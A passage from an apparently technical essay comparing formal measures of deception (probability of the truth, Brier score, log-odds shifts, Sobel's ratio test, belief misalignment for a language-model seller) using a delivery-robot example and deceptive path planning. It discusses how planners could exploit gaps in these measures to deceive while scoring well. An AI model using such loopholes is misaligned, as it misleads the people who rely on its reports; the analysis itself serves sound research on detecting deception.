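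Planners do use equivocation. In one method from *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), the agent moves to the line equidistant from its true goal and a false one, follows it, and later turns toward the true goal. If an observer initially considers the two goals equally likely and judges only by distance, the probability of the true goal stays at 1/2 until the agent turns, so the drop from the prior is zero until then. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) contrasts this ambiguity with exaggeration, in which the agent heads for a fake goal to convince a defender that the fake goal is real. In the paper's game between an attacker and a defender, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to keep its goal ambiguous at first from one starting point and to go straight to the true goal from another.

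Kim and colleagues tested their three kinds of deception on a simulated network of five agents, some real and some decoys. The adversary estimated each agent's rewards from its behavior and attacked the agent that seemed most important. It scored 1 for attacking a real agent, −1 for attacking a decoy the designers had chosen as the target, and 0 for attacking any other decoy. The results below come from simulations with one real agent, with 100 runs at a single strength setting for each kind of deception.

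| Kind of deception | Attacks on the real agent | Attacks on decoys | Adversary's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0 | 34, 21, 20 and 25 | 0 |
| Targeted | 0 | 100 on the chosen decoy | −100 |
| Equivocal | 50 | 50 on the chosen decoy | 0 |

Without deception, the adversary found the real agent in 99 or 100 runs out of 100. The number of attacks on the real agent is the closest thing here to a true-state measure, and by that count diversionary and targeted deception did equally well. Their total scores differ greatly only because the researchers decided to penalize the adversary for attacking the chosen decoy. The experiment shows that convincing an adversary of a particular falsehood can serve a designer's purpose when confusing it would not, but it doesn't show how much worse conviction is in general. All three kinds of deception kept at least 98% of the reward the system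 could have earned honestly, so the lost reward would do little to steer a planner away from any of them.

Defenders of the measure reply that the convinced worker and the confused worker are equally far from the truth. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) remarks that it might seem unreasonable for anything other than the probability of the actual outcome to matter. McCutcheon supports the reply with an example. Someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die. Amy gives heads 0.7, tails followed by a six 0.1, and tails followed by any other number 0.2. Beatrice also gives heads 0.7, but gives each of the two tails outcomes 0.15. The coin lands heads. Some scoring rules, including the Brier score, rate Amy as less accurate than Beatrice. Amy can object that they agreed about the coin and disagreed only about a die that was never rolled.

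The two workers are in the same position because both give A, the part's true destination, a probability of 0.1. They disagree only about where the part is going if it is not going to A, and nothing ever tests that disagreement.

Whether this reply is convincing depends on what the workers have to do. Suppose that going directly to the right bench saves a worker 20 minutes, going to a wrong bench saves nothing, and waiting for a colleague to confirm the destination saves 11. After honest conduct, the worker expects to save 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes by going to A, so goes there and saves 20. After the plain lie, the worker expects to save 16 minutes by going to B, but saves nothing. After spread doubt, the worker expects to save only 9 minutes with the best guess, so waits and saves 11. Compared with honest conduct, the worker loses 20 minutes after the plain lie and 9 after spread doubt, although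 the two beliefs have the same score. The worker also loses 9 minutes after elimination, because a guess is then expected to save 10 minutes and the worker waits, yet elimination's score is about a tenth of spread doubt's.

The reply is right in other situations. For example, if the part is dangerously hot and each worker only needs to stay away from wherever it is going, both will be equally willing to stand at A, because both think there is a 10% chance that it will arrive there.

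The convinced worker is not always worse off in the long run, either. Suppose both workers learn that the part is not going to B. The convinced worker's belief changes from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), while the confused worker's changes from (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) to about (0.18, 0, 0.82), so refuting the lie helps the convinced worker much more. If they learn instead that the part is not going to C, the probability of A rises to about 0.11 for the convinced worker and 0.18 for the confused one. Calling the two workers equally far from the truth is reasonable if they may still learn more, but it is a poor guide to what they will do if they have to act now. Sobel finds that ranking beliefs by the probability of the true state matches the harm done to decision-makers with what he calls logarithmic preferences, which the worker choosing a bench does not have.

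### When the agent does not know the true state

To calculate b or p, the agent has to know which state is true. If it does not, it can average the log ratio over the states, weighting each by its own probability for that state. Let r be the agent's probabilities, Q the baseline belief and P the induced posterior:

expected drop = Σ r(s) ln[Q(s)/P(s)] = D(r‖P) − D(r‖Q)

The second equality follows from a standard property of the log score, given in *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014). If the states have probabilities r, the expected log score of a belief P exceeds the best possible expected score by D(r‖P). The expected drop is therefore the amount by which the act moves the observer away from the agent's view.

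The forum post *a criteron for deception* proposes that information Alice gives Bob is deceptive if she expects it to increase the KL divergence between his view of the world and hers. The increase is measured from Bob's view before he hears the information. Since Alice may not know exactly what Bob believes, she has to average over the beliefs he might have.

Suppose the robot's delivery label is smudged, so it gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. If (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is still the honest posterior, the expected drop is 1.16 for the plain lie and 1.27 for spread doubt. The two no longer tie, but the lie has the smaller drop because it puts most of the worker's probability on B, which the robot thinks might be right. The "more than honest" belief had a drop of −0.41 when A was certain, but its expected drop is only −0.05 because it leaves B with just 0.05. Averaging the plain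 difference in probability would reward exaggeration, as in the weather forecaster's case, since this belief would score −0.21 and complete certainty in A would score −0.28.

The logarithm is the only function of the true state's probability that removes this reward when there are three or more states. Suppose the penalty is a smooth function f(p) of that probability, and the agent gives three states probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃. If the observer ends up with q₁, q₂ and q₃, the agent expects a penalty of r₁f(q₁) + r₂f(q₂) + r₃f(q₃). If this is lowest when the observer's probabilities match the agent's, then shifting a little probability from one state to another at that point must make no difference, so r₁f′(r₁) = r₂f′(r₂). This must hold whatever the agent's probabilities are, so x f′(x) is constant, and f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published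 this result in 1966, and McCutcheon has shown that f does not need to be smooth. With only two states other functions also work, which is why *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states the result for more than two outcomes.

The expected drop can be no more accurate than the agent's information. If the robot misreads the label, becomes certain of B and announces B, the worker ends up with the same belief as after the plain lie. Relative to the prior, the robot calculates a drop of −0.88, which would mean the worker's beliefs had improved, but the actual drop is 1.20.

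## Probability placed on false propositions

The convinced worker and the confused one assign the same probability to the true state, so telling them apart also requires measuring how much probability the agent's act has moved onto each false state.

Under Brian Skyrms's criterion for misleading signals, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state below its prior or raises the probability of any false state. Fallis and Lewis reject the second condition, mainly because of the shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups. Seeing that one cup is empty raises the probability of the remaining wrong cup from 1/3 to 1/2, so it misinforms you by Skyrms's criterion. The same thing happens whenever evidence rules out one false state but not another, because the eliminated state's probability shifts to the remaining states.

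Their other reason is that, under the criterion, a step and its reversal can both be misleading, and two misleading steps can add up to a clear improvement. Suppose A is true and the even prior over A, B and C becomes (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which raises the probability of B from 1/3 to 2/5. Further evidence then moves the observer to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which raises the probability of C from 1/5 to 1/4. Each step is misleading by the criterion, yet together they raise the probability of the truth and lower that of both falsehoods.

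Skyrms used the criterion to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible, describing a signalling game in which every signal counts as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis reply that every signal in that game, like the empty cup, leaves the receiver with a more accurate belief. The criterion would also severely restrict a planner. A robot that may never raise the probability of a false state could not let the worker see it drive past bench C, because that would make both A and B more likely.

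### Adding up the falsehoods

One repair is to add up the probabilities of the false states, so that a fall in one can offset a rise in another. The total is 1 − P(A), so it rises by b − p, which is the plain difference again. The plain lie and spread doubt both put 0.9 on false states, so the total does not distinguish them.

States are not the only things a worker can be wrong about. "The part is going to B or C" is false too, and one might hope that a sum over every false proposition would separate the two beliefs. It doesn't. A proposition corresponds to a set of states, and it is false if the set leaves out the true one. With n states, n − 1 are false, and they form 2ⁿ⁻¹ different sets. Each false state belongs to half of these sets, so its probability enters the sum 2ⁿ⁻² times:

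Σ P(F) over all false propositions F = 2ⁿ⁻² × [1 − P(true state)]

With three benches, the false propositions are "B", "C", "B or C" and the contradiction, which has probability zero. The plain lie gives 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8, and spread doubt gives 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.8. Both sums are twice the probability of "B or C", which is 0.9 under either belief. With ten benches the multiplier would be 256 instead of two, and the beliefs would still tie. The sum therefore gives new information only if it includes just some of the false propositions or weights them unequally.

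### What the choice of propositions does

Suppose the worker cares only about whether the part is going to B, perhaps because a delivery there would block the exit. The honest posterior gives this false proposition a probability of 0.2. The plain lie raises that by 0.6, elimination by 0.3 and spread doubt by 0.25. Elimination now looks worse than spread doubt, even though it gives the truth five times as much probability as spread doubt does. If the list contains only "going to C", the plain lie looks better than honesty, because it gives that proposition a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

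Merging states can hide the lie in the same way. If A and B are on the left of the room and C is on the right, and the only question is which side the part is going to, the worker who is convinced of B has nearly the right answer. Splitting states can exaggerate the lie. If bench B has two shelves, a list that contains "B", each of its shelves and "C" counts the probability placed on B twice, so the plain lie scores 1.7 and spread doubt scores 1.35.

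Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, accepts this dependence and makes it explicit by multiplying the score for each proposition by a weight that reflects the interests of the believer or the scorer. In one of his examples, it will be both rainy and windy this evening. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.1, and gives 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. She then rules out "neither" and rescales the rest. Her probability for rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and so does her probability for wind, so she has improved if those are the questions that matter. But her probability for the false proposition "exactly one of the two" rises from 0.6 to 0.86, so anyone who cares mainly about that proposition will think she has got worse.

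Dunn's proposal is reasonable for judging forecasters, but a planner that chose its own weights could make many lies look harmless. The weights would have to come from the observer's questions and be fixed before the planner picks an act.

### Closeness to the truth

One reason for unequal weights is that some errors are nearer to the truth than others. If a tank holds 50 litres, someone certain that it holds 51 seems less misled than someone certain that it holds 90, although both assign zero probability to the true state.

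Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, discusses the same contrast with planets. Someone who thinks the solar system has seven planets is closer to the truth than someone who thinks it has one. Being right about more propositions can't explain this because, as the philosopher Graham Oddie pointed out, the two are right about exactly the same number. This follows from the formula above, since both give the truth zero probability. For example, only the first person is right that there are at least six planets, and only the second is right that there are either one or eight.

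The propositions that favour seven are the ones people care about, and Schoenfield follows an earlier proposal to give them more weight. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the list contains only thresholds, such as "at least 1 litre" and "at least 2 litres". Someone who is certain of 51 is wrong only about "at least 51", while someone who is certain of 90 is wrong about forty thresholds, from "at least 51" to "at least 90". For an observer who is unsure, adding up the probability they place on the wrong side of each threshold gives the expected distance between their guess and the truth.

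This sum is a poor target for an agent that is unsure of the truth. It can minimize the expected total by making the observer certain of the agent's median estimate, so it has a reason to hide its doubts. Squaring the error at each threshold removes that reason, but it also makes the score depend on how the observer's probability is spread among falsehoods. Suppose there are three planets, and one person is certain there are four while another divides their probability evenly between two and four. Both have an expected distance of 1, but with squares the first scores 1 and the second 0.5. Oddie thought that someone who values closeness to the truth could not rank the second person higher, because both have put all their probability one planet away. Schoenfield replies that one can value both closeness and an even spread among falsehoods. She argues that any scoring rule that rewards closeness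 and is proper, meaning that it gives an agent no reason to exaggerate, has to take some account of that spread.

### Belief misalignment

For dialogue agents, Abdulhai and colleagues use a list of features instead of a list of thresholds. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house that has or lacks each of five features. Let φᵢ be 1 if the house has feature i and 0 if it does not, and let bᵢ be the probability the buyer gives to the house having it. Belief misalignment after n utterances by the seller is

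(1/n) × [Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(start)|]

Each distance |φᵢ − bᵢ| is the probability the buyer puts on the false answer about that feature, so the measure sums the probabilities of selected false propositions, with the prior as its baseline. A language model playing the listener supplies the values of b. The researchers introduced the measure because an older one, deceptive regret, added up how far beliefs had moved regardless of direction. The new measure also matched human ratings better.

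Suppose the buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to every feature. The seller then calls the small rooms "spacious", says truthfully that parking is never a problem, and praises the neighbours.

| Feature | True value | Before | After | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rooms | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Garage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Quiet street | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
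| New roof | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| School nearby | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The changes add up to 0.5, and dividing by three utterances gives a belief misalignment of about 0.17. The measure registers the true but misleading statement about parking, which a count of false statements would miss. It does not penalize silence about the old roof, because the buyer is no worse off than before. If an honest seller's answer had lowered the buyer's probability for a new roof to 0.1, using an honest baseline would have added 0.4 to the total.

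The result also depends on which features are listed. If "large rooms" becomes three features, one each for the living room, the kitchen and the bedrooms, the same conversation adds 1.3 instead of 0.5. If the list leaves out the garage, the conversation adds 0.3. Dividing by n is also questionable, because a seller who took six utterances to produce the same final beliefs would score half as much, though the buyer would be just as misled.

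The sum of the distances is the number of features the buyer can expect to have wrong, so it measures closeness to the truth. It can differ sharply from the probability the buyer gives the true state. Suppose a house has both a garage and a garden. One buyer thinks it has both or neither, with equal probability. Another thinks it has exactly one of them, with equal probability for each. Both buyers give each feature a probability of 0.5, so the distances add up to 1 for both, but the first gives the true state a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.

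### The Brier score

The Brier score separates conviction from confusion without any special list. It squares the error on each state and adds up the squares:

Brier score = [1 − P(A)]² + P(B)² + P(C)²

Lower is better. Squaring makes one large error cost more than two small ones with the same total, so the score penalises concentrated falsehood.

| Belief | Probability on false states | Brier score |
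|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 0.9 | 1.46 |
| Spread doubt | 0.9 | 1.215 |
| Silence | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Elimination | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Honest posterior | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| More than honest | 0.1 | 0.015 |

The plain lie is now worse than spread doubt, as many people would expect. But this ranking depends on how finely one divides the states. If bench B has three trays and the worker considers them equally likely, spread doubt is worse, scoring 1.08 against 1.03 for the plain lie.

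A more serious flaw appears when the observer starts out doubting the truth. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, imagine a murder with three suspects. Tom did it, but the detective gives him a probability of only 1/7, and gives Dick and Harry 3/7 each. Evidence then clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so the probabilities become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry. The Brier score worsens from 36/49 + 9/49 + 9/49 = 1.102 to 9/16 + 9/16 = 1.125, even though the detective has ruled out an innocent man and nearly doubled the probability that Tom did it.

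Suppose the detective has eleven suspects: Tom, who is guilty, and ten innocent people, each of whom the detective thinks is three times as likely as Tom to be the culprit. As the innocent suspects are cleared one at a time, the detective's Brier score worsens from 1.03 to 1.125, when only Tom and one other remain. It falls to zero only when the last innocent suspect is cleared. Because true information can worsen the score in this way, a robot that tried to minimise a worker's Brier score would sometimes hide the fact that it was not going to C.

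Lewis and Fallis conclude that a measure of inaccuracy must satisfy a principle they call Elimination, which says that a belief becomes more accurate when the probability of a false state drops to zero and the other probabilities keep the same ratios. The log score satisfies this principle, improving from 1.95 to 1.39 as Tom's probability rises. The spherical rule, which is 1 minus the probability of the true state divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, also satisfies it. The spherical rule still gives the plain lie a worse score than spread doubt, though only slightly (0.88 against 0.84), so a designer can penalise conviction without accepting the Brier score's flaw.

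### Is elimination always an improvement?

Fallis and Lewis first published the objection in 2016, and defenders of the Brier score have answered it in several ways. One answer is that the detective could not have known the score would get worse, because before the evidence came in, updating on it gave the best expected Brier score. That is true, but it concerns whether the detective reasoned well, whereas a planner that knows the true state needs the actual distance between the detective's belief and the truth.

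Dunn argues that ruling out a falsehood can leave someone worse off. He describes an observer who gives 0.2 to the first of three true propositions and about 0.8 to each of the other two. Almost all of the 0.2 is on the possibility that the first is true and the other two are false. When the observer learns that the first is true, the probability of each of the others falls from about 0.8 to about 0.03. The probability that all three are true has risen fivefold, but it is still under 0.02, and the observer is now wrong about two things instead of one. Dunn calls this a bad trade. Lewis and Fallis accept that closeness to the truth can outweigh accuracy in such cases, but they reply that closeness plays no part in the murder example, where Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is.

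For cases like the murder, Dunn answers that the detective has committed too heavily to one falsehood. Lewis and Fallis agree that concentrating probability on one falsehood can be bad in itself, so going from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) would be a clear loss. But they deny that this concentration should outweigh the rise in Tom's probability.

*Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) looks for such cases in the history of science. In 1887, the Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, a medium for light through which the Earth was supposed to move, but it did not distinguish between an ether that the Earth drags along and the true theory, that there is no ether. If a physicist of the time gave the true theory a probability of 0.04 and the two ether theories 0.48 each, the experiment worsened their Brier score from 1.38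 to about 1.7.

That physicist ended up more than 90% sure of a falsehood, which is exactly Dunn's complaint. Lewis and colleagues offer a milder case, about the causes of autism, in which the final probabilities are close to even. They report that ruling out vaccines raises the score from 0.555 to 0.562, but the rise comes from rounding the final probabilities to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, the score falls to 0.554. In another of their cases, with eleven hypotheses, the score does rise even though no false hypothesis ends up much above 0.1, but only from 0.90905 to 0.90907. The large reversals in their examples all involve someone who becomes nearly certain of something false, so Dunn's diagnosis fits those examples better than Lewis and colleagues allow.

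Weighting by closeness to the truth corrects the score in some of the historical cases. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that doctors' hands carried childbed fever, though he blamed particles from corpses instead of microbes. A follower's Brier score over the four combinations of "hands or not" and "microbes or not" worsens, rising from 1.67 to 1.96. If one scores only the two separate questions and their negations, it improves, falling from 3.26 to 1.96. The weighting doesn't correct the score for Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light, which moved people from Newton's particles to Huygens's waves. Light has features of both, so they became more right about waves but more wrong about discrete units. Lewis and colleagues find that the weighted score still worsens, from 1.31 to 1.90. Belief misalignment, which adds up plain distances, is 1.00 both before and after.

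Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions whether the evidence about Harry was neutral between Tom and Dick. It was neutral in ratio, since both probabilities rose by three quarters, but in absolute terms Dick's rose by 0.32 and Tom's by 0.11. Park proves that the Brier score never gets worse when the true state's probability rises by at least as much, in absolute terms, as that of every false state. Whether the Brier score is a good measure therefore depends on whether changes should be compared by ratio or by difference. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, which is a reason to compare ratios when the observer will keep updating.

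Park's best argument against ratios uses a card game. Someone draws a card from a full deck. You hold a ticket in a lottery that will go ahead only if the card is a heart. You learn that the card is not black. It is a heart, and your ticket will win. If the question is whether the card is a heart, a diamond or black, your Brier score improves from 0.875 to 0.5. If the possibilities also include whether your ticket wins, and you gave it one chance in 100 given a heart, the score worsens from 1.37 to 1.49, because most of the new probability has gone to diamonds and to hearts with a losing ticket. If you gave it one chance in two, the score improves. The log score improves by ln 2 in all three versions. Park regards this insensitivity to how the possibilities are divided as a fault, but it would suit a designer who cannot tell in advance how finely an observer divides them.

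## Shifts in log-odds against the truth

The third measure is how far a message shifts the observer's log-odds against the truth. If A is the true state, Q the baseline belief and P the induced posterior, the shift against A relative to a false state s is

shift(s) = ln[Q(A)/Q(s)] − ln[P(A)/P(s)]

Each false state has its own shift. Under the honest posterior, bench A is three times as likely as B. After the plain lie, A is only an eighth as likely as B, so the odds fall by a factor of 24 and the shift is ln 24, or 3.18 nats. Against C, the odds fall from 3:1 to 1:1, a shift of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

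### Why the prior drops out

Take the prior as the baseline. Bayes' rule divides the probabilities of A and s by the same total, which cancels in their ratio, so hearing message m simply adds ln[π(m | A)/π(m | s)] to the observer's log-odds. The shift is that term with its sign reversed:

shift(s) = ln[π(m | s)/π(m | A)]

The shift in log-odds against the truth is the log likelihood ratio of the message under the observer's model of the agent, which does not include the prior. The prior also cancels if the baseline is the belief that an honest message would have produced, because the observer starts from the same prior in both cases. A planner that uses this measure therefore has to guess how the observer interprets messages, but not what the observer believed beforehand.

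In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the same quantity "weight of evidence". The final log-odds of a hypothesis are its initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence, so a shift against A relative to B is weight of evidence for B. Alan Turing, who worked with Good on codebreaking during the Second World War, proposed the "ban" as a unit, equal to a factor of ten in the odds. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, is a factor of about 5/4 (0.23 nats), which Good considered roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can notice. The plain lie's shift relative to B is nearly 14 decibans.

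Good derives the measure from a few requirements. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The final probability should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. These two requirements make the weight a function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add together, that function must be a logarithm.

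He rejects the plain difference in probability as a measure of evidence. Moving from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are both rises of 1/4, but the second would take infinitely strong evidence, and a rise of 1/4 from 0.9 is impossible. He makes a similar objection to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial probability, which is the log ratio of the true-state measure with its sign reversed. The objection does not count against using either as a measure of accuracy, which should depend on the observer's final belief.

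### One message, two observers

Suppose bench C is closed, so the part is going to A or B. Two workers hear the robot announce "B" when the part is really going to A. Both think the robot would announce "B" 90% of the time if the part were going to B and 10% of the time if it were going to A. They differ only in how sure they were of A at first.

| | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) before | 0.5 | 0.99 |
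| P(A) after | 0.1 | 0.917 |
| Plain difference | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Log ratio | 1.61 | 0.08 |
| Log-odds shift | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The log-odds shift is the better measure of how deceptive the message was. The robot told both workers the same lie, and the second worker's probability fell less because of something they already knew. Suppose two more robots repeat the lie and the second worker treats the three reports as independent. The worker's probability for A falls from 0.99 to 0.917, then to 0.55 and then to 0.12. Scoring each robot by the plain difference would penalise the third nearly six times as heavily as the first for the same lie.

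The change in probability usually reflects the harm better, because only the first worker will now walk to the wrong bench. But harm also depends on what the observer has to decide. If the workers may skip a safety check only when they are at least 95% sure of the destination, the message means the second worker must do a check that could otherwise have been skipped, whereas the first would have had to do one anyway.

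Honest evidence can also shift the log-odds against the truth. In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded to give a six a third of the time. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, so if the die is fair, an honest report of a six shifts the log-odds by 0.69 against the truth. If the shift is measured from the prior, the reporter counts as having misled the listener, but the shift is zero if it is measured from the honest posterior.

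If the observer's model of the agent is accurate, large shifts against the truth have to be rare. Turing proved that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Factors cannot be negative, so a factor of nine or more can occur at most one time in nine. A robot that says "B" on 10% of its trips to A is already close to that limit. If it says "B" on more than one in nine of those trips and this still shifts the workers' odds towards B by a factor of nine, their model of the robot is inaccurate.

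### Observers that do not follow Bayes' rule

The shift in log-odds is independent of the prior only if the observer gives the prior full weight, and language models often do not. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) recorded how likely models were to give each possible answer to a question, then showed them a proposed answer from a tool or a user, such as a calculator reporting that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 (it is 127). Kawada and Kellis model the final log-odds as the initial log-odds times a weight, plus a term for the new evidence. For a Bayesian observer, the weight is 1. On arithmetic, the models' weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 and were higher when the proposed answer came from a user than when the same value came from a tool.

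If the prior has a weight of 0.5, the first worker's probability of A in the example still falls to 0.1, because discounting doesn't change even odds. The second worker's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.53, a log-odds shift of 4.49. The more confident observer then has the larger drop in probability and about twice the log-odds shift. A planner dealing with an observer who discounts the prior therefore has to estimate that prior.

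*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes testing whether a model's updates follow the theorem by correlating the changes in its log-odds with the log likelihood ratios it assigns to the evidence. This would show whether stronger evidence produces larger shifts. But the correlation would be the same if every shift were half the size it should be, so a planner would also have to check the sizes.

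### Sobel's ratio test

With more than two states, a message may improve the odds of the truth against one rival and worsen them against another. Sobel makes no judgment in such mixed cases. He calls a message deceptive if, compared with some other message the sender could have sent, it lowers the odds of the truth against at least one rival and raises them against none. In his later work, he calls this "proportional deception".

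Here is the test applied to the five beliefs, with the honest posterior as the alternative:

| Belief | Shift relative to B | Shift relative to C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 3.18 | 1.10 | worse |
| Spread doubt | 2.60 | 2.60 | worse |
| Silence | 1.10 | 1.10 | worse |
| Elimination | 1.10 | −∞ | no ranking |
| More than honest | −1.79 | −1.79 | better |

Elimination makes A less likely relative to B than honest conduct would, but it also rules out C. Measuring shifts from the prior, rather than from the belief that honest conduct would produce, reduces every shift by 1.10. Elimination then causes no shift in the odds between A and B and still rules out C, so it counts as an improvement, as it should in the shell game.

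Sobel's formal definition looks quite different. It makes the belief P deceptive relative to Q if P is a mixture of Q and a belief that is certainly wrong:

P = pQ + (1 − p)ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(A) = 0

The plain lie produces a mixture of the honest posterior, with weight 1/6, and a belief that assigns probability 0.92 to B, 0.08 to C and 0 to A, with weight 5/6. Elimination does not produce a mixture of the honest posterior and a belief that rules out A. Lowering the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.5 in such a mixture would require giving the honest posterior a weight of p = 5/6, which would leave C with a probability of at least 1/6, more than elimination gives it.

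To show that the two definitions agree, we start with a mixture P of Q and ρ. Since ρ assigns A zero probability, P(A) = pQ(A). Every rival s has P(s) ≥ pQ(s), because ρ can only add to its probability, so the odds of A do not rise against any rival. They fall against each rival to which ρ assigns positive probability, and there must be at least one.

Now suppose the odds on A rise against no rival and fall against at least one, and let p = P(A)/Q(A). Then P(s) ≥ pQ(s) for every rival s, with strict inequality for at least one. Summing over all the states gives 1 > p. The remainder P − pQ is never negative and is zero at A. Dividing it by 1 − p makes it sum to one and gives ρ.

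Since p is less than 1, a message that fails the ratio test always lowers the probability of the truth below what the alternative would have given. A message can also do this while passing the test, as happens with elimination.

### The price of caution

The example has six beliefs, including the honest posterior, and so 15 pairs. The ratio test ranks 12 of them. It cannot rank the plain lie against spread doubt, because the lie is worse relative to B and better relative to C. It also cannot rank elimination against the honest posterior, or even against "more than honest", which gives the truth a probability of 0.9. Adding states makes it harder for the odds against every rival to agree. If each rival's odds were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the test could rank half of all pairs when there are two rivals but only one in 512 when there are ten.

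A planner could exploit these gaps. Suppose a robot leaves the worker at (0.01, 0.99, 0). This belief is badly wrong, but it rules out C, so the test does not count it as worse than the honest posterior. Sobel's full definition does better here because it compares the message with every message the robot could have sent. If the robot could have just said "not C" and left the worker at (0.5, 0.5, 0), its actual message was deceptive.

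Sobel has the opposite worry, that his definition may count too much as deception, because many alternative beliefs can make a given belief deceptive. He therefore defines "strong deception", in which the alternative belief must be on the straight line between the induced belief and certainty in the truth, so that the odds of the truth fall by the same factor against every rival. Relative to the honest posterior, spread doubt and silence meet this condition, but the plain lie does not, because it lowers the odds 24-fold against B and threefold against C. A planner that avoided only strong deception relative to the honest posterior could therefore tell the plain lie but not keep silent.

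### Reducing the shifts to one number

A planner that has to weigh deception against delivery time needs a single score. There are three obvious ways to get one from the shifts, shown here against the honest posterior:

| Belief | Worst rival | Average over rivals | Truth against everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 3.18 | 2.14 | 2.60 |
| Spread doubt | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Silence | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
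| Elimination | 1.10 | −∞ | 0.41 |
| More than honest | −1.79 | −1.79 | −1.79 |

The worst rival is the false state with the largest shift. This score is higher for the plain lie than for spread doubt, does not depend on the prior, and stays the same if bench B is split into equally likely trays. It is zero or less exactly when the odds of the truth have not fallen against any rival, so a planner that keeps it there never does worse than the baseline by the ratio test. But ruling out C does not lower the score, so elimination ties with silence. The score can also be too sensitive to remote possibilities. If a message raises the probability of a fourth bench from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves A at 0.6, the score is 6.9, more than twice that of the plain lie. Ignoring rivals that the observer considers very unlikely would fix this, but would require guessing the observer's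 beliefs again.

By the average, spread doubt is worse than the plain lie. The geometry in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The paper represents beliefs and messages as vectors of log-ratios, so that updating by Bayes' rule means adding the message's vector to the prior's. With three states, the vectors lie in a plane, and the directions that favour A, B and C are 120 degrees apart. Measured from the even prior, spread doubt points directly away from A and has length 1.23. The plain lie is longer, at 1.70, but it points towards B, so its component directly away from A is only half its length, 0.85. The average is proportional to this component.

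The average also depends on how one divides the states. With three trays at bench B, the plain lie's average rises to 2.66 and exceeds that of spread doubt. The length of the vector, which Noé and colleagues offer as a measure of the overall strength of evidence, cannot replace the average because it ignores direction. Moving a worker from the even prior to either the honest posterior or (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) gives a length of 0.90.

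Comparing the truth with all its alternatives together means taking the log-odds of A against "not A". This measure treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 symmetrically. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98, which barely changed the true-state measure, now scores 3.01, the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.001. But the score depends only on the baseline and final probabilities of the truth, so the plain lie and spread doubt again score the same.

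Grouping B and C as "not A" also makes the score depend partly on the prior again. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states that the factor for a compound hypothesis is the average of the factors for its component hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose a message is eight times as likely if the part is going to B as if it is going to A, and just as likely if it is going to C as if it is going to A. Measured from the prior, the message's score is ln 4.5, or 1.50, for a worker who initially considers B and C equally likely. The score is 1.99 for a worker who initially considers B nine times as likely as C, and 0.53 for one who considers C nine times as likely as B.

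### When the observer rules out a state

If a worker believes the robot would never say "B" on the way to A, the announcement reduces the worker's probability of A to zero, and the shift relative to B is infinite. If the worker rules out a false state instead, the shift relative to that state is minus infinity. This makes the average misleading, because ruling out one false state outweighs any finite shifts toward the others. For example, the belief (0.01, 0.99, 0) would score better than the honest posterior.

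The geometry of Noé and colleagues excludes zeros. For priors, they appeal to Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which forbids giving a hypothesis a prior probability of zero or one because no evidence could then change it. Someone who has disproved a hypothesis should drop it from the list. But dropping C from the comparison would remove the only credit that elimination gets, so elimination would come out worse than the honest posterior.

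A message can also be impossible in some state, which gives it a likelihood of zero there. Noé and colleagues recommend replacing the zero with a positive number, and as with the log ratio, the choice of number affects the average. If elimination leaves C with a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly, the average shift is −0.85. If it leaves C with a probability of one in a million, the average is −5.46. The worst-rival score is 1.10 in both cases, and the ratio test still gives no ranking because it uses only the directions of the shifts.

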